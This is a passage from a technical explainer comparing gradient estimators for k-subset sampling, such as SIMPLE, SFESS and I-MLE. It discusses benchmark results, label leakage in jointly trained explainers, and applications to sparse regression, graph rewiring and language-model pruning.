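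| Task | SIMPLE | SFESS, 32 samples | SFESS, no variance reduction | I-MLE | SoftSub, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection, k = 30 (error) | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.173 |
| Feature selection, k = 50 (error) | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.146 |
| Autoencoder, ten subsets (loss) | 81.90 | 90.04 | 205.72 | 99.74 | 95.05 |
| Autoencoder, twenty subsets (loss) | 67.96 | 68.83 | 205.86 | 84.55 | 73.90 |
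| Nearest neighbours (accuracy) | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.740 | 0.950 |

Without variance reduction, the score function estimator learned nothing useful in the autoencoder task, so its poor reputation has some basis. With 32 samples, it performed about as well as SIMPLE overall. It did slightly better at feature selection, while SIMPLE did better on the autoencoders, by a wide margin with ten subsets. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, SFESS again did better at feature selection (0.320 against 0.327 for k = 30, where lower is better). The autoencoder results there were closer. SIMPLE did better with ten subsets (225.19 against 227.73), and SFESS did better with twenty (218.39 against 218.82).

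The nearest-neighbour task is a poor test of SIMPLE's bias. Its training loss is the negative of the fraction of sampled neighbours with the right label. This loss is linear in z, so SIMPLE's gradient with respect to the logits is exact.

SFESS also evaluated the loss 32 times per step, while SIMPLE evaluated it once. Averaging SIMPLE over 32 subsets would reduce its variance too, though not its bias, but Wijk and colleagues did not run that comparison. They found that the extra samples added little time to a training step, but their networks were small. They name the repeated evaluations as the main limitation of SFESS, since these can require a lot of computation or be impossible for some models.

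Their other limitation is the bias from the Gumbel top-k shortcut. In the running example, this bias distorts the gradient much less than SIMPLE's approximation does. With b = (0, 1, 0), SFESS with the shortcut averages about (0.008, −0.308, 0.300), whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is above 0.999. Anyone who has implemented SIMPLE can also easily make SFESS unbiased, because SIMPLE's table supplies exact samples z and the marginals μ, and the gradient of the log-probability is z − μ.

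### Unequal weights and exact zeros

SIMPLE assumes that every item takes up one place. The dynamic-programming method of Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues gives SIMPLE's marginals when the smoothing term is Shannon entropy. It also handles the knapsack problem, in which items have different weights and the total weight of the chosen items is limited. This would suit a model that has to pick sentences for a summary of at most 200 words. The columns of the table then stand for the capacity left instead of the number of places left, so the weights must be whole numbers and the amount of computation grows with the limit.

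Suppose the three items in the running example weigh 2, 1 and 1, and the limit is 2. The model can choose nothing, any single item, or items 2 and 3 together. The exponentials of the total scores of these five selections are 1, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 6.5. Item 1 is selected with probability 4/6.5, or about 0.62, down from 0.95 when every item took one place.

The smoothing term can also be changed from Shannon entropy, which keeps every marginal strictly between 0 and 1, to Gini or Tsallis entropy, which allows marginals of exactly 0 or 1. With Gini entropy, each step of the table includes the item with probability ½ + (a − b)/(2γ), cut off at 0 and 1. Here a and b are the best smoothed scores with and without the item, and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. For item 3 in the original example, a is 0 and b is 1.386, so with γ = 1 the formula gives −0.19. The probability is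 therefore 0, and the layer selects {1,2} every time.

One drawback is that the marginals now depend on the order of the items. Another is that small changes in the logits have no effect once the probabilities hit the cut-offs. In this example, J is therefore zero and the logits get no training signal. A larger γ would restore the signal.

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues tested these options on averages of three MNIST images of different digits. An autoencoder had to choose three of ten digit classes and reconstruct the averaged image from them. Over 30 training runs, the Gini and Tsallis versions reconstructed the images better than SIMPLE, both with sampled subsets and with the marginals passed on directly. They also converged quickly to definite sets of three digits. The task suits the Gini and Tsallis versions because each image contains exactly three digits, so there is a single right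 answer.

A second experiment is weaker support for SIMPLE's type of gradient than it looks. It tried to recover hidden logits by minimising the squared error between the layer's output and the marginals those logits produce. Sampling a subset and differentiating the marginals worked almost as well as passing the marginals through directly, while methods that always chose the top-scoring subset failed. But for a squared error, the average sampled estimate is exactly the gradient of the loss at the marginals, as in the calculation with b above. The bias therefore led towards the hidden logits, whereas the true gradient of the expected loss would have led away from them, towards a single fixed subset.

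### Which estimator to use

If the downstream model is a black box, such as an external simulator or a program with no derivatives, SIMPLE can't be used. SFESS is then the natural choice, preferably with exact samples, if the model can be run several times per input.

If the model is differentiable but takes a lot of compute to run, SIMPLE is the better default, since it needs one run per input and has no temperature or step size to tune. If the model takes little compute, both SIMPLE and SFESS are worth trying. One can check SIMPLE's bias directly by freezing the network partway through training, averaging the exact-sampling version of SFESS over several thousand subsets, and comparing the direction of that average with the direction of SIMPLE's average. If there are few enough subsets to enumerate, doing so gives the exact gradient, and no estimator is needed.

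ReinMax and its variants have the better record for choosing a single item. SIMPLE can use a different k for each input, but it can't learn k by gradient descent. Neural conditional Poisson sampling, published by Pervez, Lippe and Gavves in 2023, can learn k alongside the logits. According to Wijk and colleagues, it does this by letting the subset size vary slightly around k, and it scales better than SoftSub. The method's gradients are biased, and its varying subset size makes it unsuitable for a task that needs exactly ten words every time.

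For items of unequal size, the knapsack version is the obvious replacement. The Gini and Tsallis versions are worth trying when the marginals themselves must contain exact zeros, for instance because the downstream network receives them instead of a sample. If only the sampled subset needs to be sparse, SIMPLE already provides that.

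## Applying it: explanations, sparse regression, discrete codes and graphs

### Explaining a beer rating

To explain beer ratings through a few words from each review, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on BeerAdvocate, a collection of reviews that rate each beer's appearance, aroma, palate and taste. They trained a separate model for each aspect, using 80,000 reviews for appearance and 70,000 for each of the others. The items are the words of a review, up to 350, and k is 5, 10 or 15. Four convolutional layers and one dense layer compute the logits, and the downstream network predicts the rating from the chosen words.

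Test error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Subset precision is the share of chosen words that human annotators marked as relevant to that aspect's rating, measured on 993 annotated reviews. The table gives both multiplied by 100, as means and standard deviations over ten models.

| Aspect and k | Error: SIMPLE | Error: SoftSub | Error: I-MLE | Precision: SIMPLE | Precision: SoftSub | Precision: I-MLE |
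|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 | 2.35 ± 0.28 | 2.48 ± 0.10 | 2.51 ± 0.05 | 66.81 ± 7.56 | 52.86 ± 7.08 | 65.47 ± 4.95 |
| Palate, 10 | 2.68 ± 0.06 | 2.94 ± 0.08 | 2.96 ± 0.04 | 44.78 ± 2.75 | 39.17 ± 3.17 | 40.73 ± 3.15 |
| Taste, 10 | 2.11 ± 0.02 | 2.18 ± 0.10 | 2.38 ± 0.04 | 42.31 ± 0.61 | 41.98 ± 1.42 | 41.38 ± 1.55 |
| Aroma, 5 | 2.27 ± 0.05 | 2.57 ± 0.12 | 2.62 ± 0.05 | 57.30 ± 3.04 | 54.06 ± 6.29 | 54.76 ± 2.50 |
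| Aroma, 10 | 2.23 ± 0.03 | 2.67 ± 0.14 | 2.71 ± 0.10 | 47.17 ± 2.11 | 44.44 ± 2.27 | 47.98 ± 2.26 |
| Aroma, 15 | 3.20 ± 0.04 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.18 | 53.18 ± 1.09 | 37.78 ± 1.71 | 39.56 ± 2.07 |

SIMPLE had the lowest error in five of the six settings, though its lead over SoftSub for appearance and taste was within the spread of the results. L2X, the earlier explainer that draws its words independently, had at least twice SIMPLE's error in every setting. SIMPLE's precision was mostly close to I-MLE's.

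The exception is aroma with fifteen words, where SIMPLE had by far the best precision but the highest error of the three methods in the table. The words that best matched the annotators' choices were therefore worse for predicting the rating. SIMPLE's error was also well above its error with ten words, which is odd because a network that receives fifteen words could learn to ignore five of them. The paper doesn't explain the increase, and one bad run can't account for it because the ten models had similar errors.

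### What agreement with annotators shows

The downstream network receives only the chosen words, but the encoder reads the whole review, so it can predict the rating itself and encode it in its choice of words. Suppose it picks "pours" from every favourable review and "glass" from every unfavourable one. The downstream network will learn this code and predict well. Both words concern appearance, so annotators may have marked both, in which case the explanation would be worthless despite having perfect precision. A choice of ten words out of a hundred can carry 44 bits, and a rating on a ten-point scale needs fewer than four.

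Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated the problem in L2X and INVASE, two explainers that train the selector and the predictor together. They trained L2X to choose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel is too little to identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the image and signalled the answer through the pixel's position. They also proved that such codes can be optimal. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises extra features, the best solution selects at most one feature.

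Joint training can also hide a feature that matters only because it determines which other features matter. In their example, heart imaging best predicts a chest pain patient's risk of death when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. The selector can pick the right scan and leave troponin out, because the choice of scan already reveals the troponin result. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that L2X and INVASE can also leak information in a broader setting, where the output depends on which side of a threshold a feature falls.

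SIMPLE changes the gradient but keeps the joint objective, so this incentive remains. A better gradient might even help the network find a code. Random sampling does little to prevent this, since training can push the logits so far apart that the sampler nearly always returns the same subset.

Agreement with annotators is still some evidence against the crudest codes, in which the choice of words is arbitrary. The encoder never sees the annotations during training, so such a code would select the words annotators marked only about as often as chance. Precision well above chance would show that the encoder finds passages about the right aspect, but not that the prediction depends on what the chosen words mean. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the precision of randomly chosen words, which would be the natural baseline.

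*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) turns this into a definition. A selector has no label leakage if

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

where $x_S$ stands for the values of the chosen features. The code above fails this condition. Good and bad reviews alike contain "pours", so its presence reveals little about the rating, but knowing that the selector chose it settles the matter.

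Jethani and colleagues propose such a test, EVAL-X. It trains a separate evaluator to predict the target from randomly chosen features, keeping each with probability one half. Random choices contain no code, so the evaluator can't learn one. If it then predicts poorly from the selector's choices, the original predictor was probably relying on a code. Retraining the evaluator on the selector's choices would undermine the test, because the evaluator could learn the code too. Their explainer, REAL-X, avoids joint training by using a predictor trained on random subsets.

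Ahmed and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the beer reviews. For such a test, training on random ten-word subsets would fit better than training on random halves, since a random half of a hundred-word review almost never contains as few as ten words. SIMPLE's sampler produces random ten-word subsets when all the logits are equal.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that pass even EVAL-X while deliberately encoding a prediction. One method picks words using the likelihood ratio between words and labels, so the words are predictive in general, whether or not the model used them. On movie reviews, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such words, close enough to the full-text result to escape detection.

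*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation based on the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the full input does. For example, ten words of praise from a beer review that also contains complaints would have this effect, even though each word would be genuine evidence.

### Recovering an equation from data

Sparse regression seeks the equation that governs how a quantity v varies over space and time. The items are candidate terms for v's rate of change, built from v and its spatial derivatives. There is no encoder, so training adjusts each term's logit directly. The sampler picks k terms, linear regression fits their coefficients, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the fit is the loss. After training, the most probable subset gives the terms of the equation.

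Ahmed and colleagues tested this on data from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has chaotic solutions:

$$v_t = -v_{xx} - v_{xxxx} - v\,v_x$$

The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time and space. With k set to 3, SIMPLE chose the three correct terms, and regression on them gave an RMSE of 0.00622. PySINDy, the established solver whose developers collected the data, got the same RMSE. Once a method has found the right terms, ordinary regression determines their coefficients, so SIMPLE could at best match PySINDy.

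The test is fairly easy in two respects. SIMPLE was given the number of terms in the equation, three, which a scientist with an unknown equation would not have. A small library of candidate terms also doesn't need a gradient estimator, because a computer could fit every subset. Twenty terms, for example, give only 1,140 subsets of three. Ahmed and colleagues don't state the size of their library.

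### Codes made of subsets

In the autoencoder experiment, the items are positions in a binary code. The encoder turns a 784-pixel MNIST image into twenty groups of twenty logits, and the sampler switches on k positions in each group, where k is 10 or 1. The decoder reconstructs the image from the resulting code.

The prior in the negative ELBO is uniform here: it gives each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible subsets the same probability. The penalty for straying from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which simplifies because the logarithm of the prior is the same for every subset:

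$$D = \sum_z p(z)\log p(z) - \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} = \log\binom{n}{k} - H$$

H is the entropy of the k-subset distribution, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads probability over the subsets. For a group with ten of its twenty positions switched on, D is zero if all subsets are equally likely and reaches log 184,756, about 12.1 nats, if the encoder always picks the same subset.

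Earlier work approximated this divergence with a softmax that ignored the subset constraint. Ahmed and colleagues compute it exactly by reusing the probability table $a[i,j]$. Let $h[i,j]$ be the entropy of choosing j of the first i items, and let q be the probability that the sampler includes item i when it has j places left. Then

$$h[i,j] = H(q) + q\,h[i-1,j-1] + (1-q)\,h[i-1,j]$$

where $H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy of the single yes/no choice. The total uncertainty is the uncertainty about item i plus the average uncertainty about the items that remain.

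In the running example, the sampler includes item 3 with probability 5/21, and this choice has an entropy of 0.549 nats. If it leaves item 3 out, it must include the other two items, so no uncertainty remains. If it includes item 3, it then chooses between items 1 and 2 with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and this second choice has an entropy of 0.500 nats. The total entropy is 0.549 + 5/21 × 0.500 = 0.668 nats, and the divergence is log 3 − 0.668 = 0.431 nats.

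The recursion above follows the proof in the paper. Algorithm 4 as printed uses the indices $h[i-1,j]$ and $h[i-1,j+1]$ instead, and would give 0.549 here if the code treated the missing cell as zero. Its loop also starts at item k, but later rows depend on entries from earlier ones, so an implementation should start at item 1.

A shortcut avoids the recursion altogether. The log-probability of a subset is its total score minus $\log Z_k$, so averaging over subsets gives

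$$H = \log Z_k - \sum_i \theta_i\mu_i$$

In the running example this is 1.658 − 0.990 = 0.668, using quantities that SIMPLE has already computed. Either way, the divergence is a smooth function of the logits, so ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient. SIMPLE's approximation is needed only for the gradient of the reconstruction error.

With ten positions per group, SIMPLE reached a much lower test loss than I-MLE did with either of two kinds of noise. Ahmed and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the exact objective but don't say how much. They report no run of I-MLE with the exact divergence, which would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the gradient estimator. The comparison with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, at one position per group, avoids this ambiguity because only the backward pass differed.

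### Rewiring graphs

A message-passing neural network updates each node of a graph with information from its neighbours. Information moves one edge per layer, so distant atoms in a molecule may never influence each other, or their signals may have to squeeze through a few connections. Qian and colleagues, including all four researchers who developed SIMPLE, address this by learning to change the graph. The items are candidate edges. One network scores them, SIMPLE picks a fixed number to add and a fixed number to delete, and a downstream message-passing network predicts from the altered graph.

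They compared three estimators in this model on datasets of molecules:

| Method | ZINC, no edge features (error) | ZINC, edge features (error) | Alchemy (error) | OGBG-molhiv (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 0.139 ± 0.001 | 0.085 ± 0.002 | 6.447 ± 0.057 | 0.795 ± 0.009 |
| I-MLE | 0.151 ± 0.001 | 0.104 ± 0.008 | 6.692 ± 0.061 | 0.774 ± 0.015 |
| SoftSub, straight-through | 0.153 ± 0.003 | 0.103 ± 0.008 | 6.858 ± 0.090 | 0.760 ± 0.025 |
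| No rewiring | 0.258 ± 0.006 | 0.207 ± 0.006 | 11.12 ± 0.690 | 0.775 ± 0.011 |

SIMPLE ranked first on every dataset, which is some of the best evidence for it in a realistic model. The choice of estimator sometimes determined whether rewiring was worth doing. A remedy that takes less computation is to give the original network positional encodings, extra inputs that describe where each node sits in the graph. On ZINC with edge features, that alone reduced the error to 0.101, about the same as rewiring with I-MLE or SoftSub. Among the estimators, only SIMPLE did clearly better. GPS, a graph transformer that lets all nodes exchange information directly, did better still, at 0.070.

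On an artificial task that required counting labels at the leaves of a tree, the model learned to connect the leaves directly to the root, so one layer of message passing was enough. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of different graphs that ordinary message passing can't tell apart, deleting edges according to a suitable distribution almost always separates the two graphs, while deleting edges at random almost never does. For other pairs, no choice of logits separates the graphs better than random deletion.

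### Choosing the objects behind an answer

Tilli and Vu applied four estimators to answering questions about pictures. Each picture comes as a scene graph whose nodes are objects. The sampler selects among these objects, using a logit for each that measures how well it matches the question. It keeps a fixed number k of them, and a graph network answers the question from the part of the graph that remains. They tried several values of k.

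Adaptive I-MLE, which adjusts its own step size, averaged 93.34% accuracy (± 0.99), compared with 91.05% (± 3.44) for SIMPLE and 81.13% (± 8.07) for plain I-MLE. The same network with access to the whole graph averaged 92.14%, so the better estimators produced explanations with little or no loss of accuracy. Straight-through SoftSub reached only 30.61%.

These averages cover runs with different subset sizes, batch sizes and other settings, so they partly measure how much tuning each method needs. SIMPLE has no settings of its own, but it can still need tuning, since it fell behind adaptive I-MLE at small batch sizes.

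Sixty people then judged the explanations, each choosing between two selected subgraphs 18 times. Adaptive I-MLE won 226 comparisons and lost 155, SIMPLE won 200 and lost 263, and I-MLE won 181 and lost 189. The rest were ties. Tilli and Vu's statistical model ranks adaptive I-MLE first and SIMPLE narrowly ahead of I-MLE. That second place is doubtful because SIMPLE lost far more comparisons than it won, while I-MLE won almost as many as it lost.

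Tilli and Vu also found that the human ranking matched two automatic measures, which count how often words from the answer and from the question appear among the selected objects. But they compared only three methods, so a random ranking would match one time in six. As with the beer reviews, we can't tell from people's preferences whether the selection contains a code.

### One choice at a time in probabilistic circuits

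A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution and makes it possible to calculate many of its probabilities exactly. To draw a sample, one starts at the output and works back to the inputs, choosing one branch at every sum. Each choice is a case of k-subset sampling in which the items are the branches of the sum and k is 1.

Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, used a probabilistic circuit as the encoder of an autoencoder and a neural network as the decoder. The circuit can encode an image with missing pixels because it can sum over every value those pixels might have. SIMPLE carries the gradient from the decoder back through the sampled branches. When they cut off this gradient, the reconstruction error on complete MNIST images rose from 4.13 to 55.21. This shows that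 the circuit needs a training signal from the decoder, but they did not repeat the experiment with Gumbel-softmax instead of SIMPLE.

In a smaller task comparing SIMPLE with Gumbel-softmax, a single sum with 64 branches had to learn a fixed target distribution. After 1,000 steps, the divergence from the target was 0.0033 with SIMPLE and 0.0817 with Gumbel-softmax. SIMPLE needed only about 100 steps to match Gumbel-softmax's final result.

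That gap of about 25 times probably overstates the accuracy of SIMPLE's gradient. The loss was the squared error between samples from the learned distribution and samples from the target. If it compares samples one pair at a time, as the description suggests, matching the target does not minimise it. For example, if a target picks the first of two branches 70% of the time, copying it gives an expected error of 0.84, while always picking the first branch gives 0.60. An exact gradient would therefore lead away from the target, while SIMPLE's bias leads towards it, as in Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues' experiment with hidden logits.

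### Pruning language models

Pruning a large language model can be treated as a huge number of small k-subset problems. Some graphics processors run faster when exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so the task is to choose which two to keep in each group of four. The items are the four weights, k is 2, and the downstream network is the language model.

In *Reservoir of Importance*, Dinh, Ta and colleagues (2026) learn these choices with SoftSub's relaxation. Their method needs only one score per weight, while an earlier method, MaskLLM, learns one for every possible subset, which means 6 scores for two weights out of four and 28 for two out of eight. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the two methods had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, when keeping two weights out of four (14.89 against 14.91 for MaskLLM). With two out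 of eight, the newer method had lower perplexity (32.33 against 34.72).

SIMPLE could be used here too. It also needs one logit per weight, and the language model would train with exact zeros instead of fractional weights. Dinh and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.
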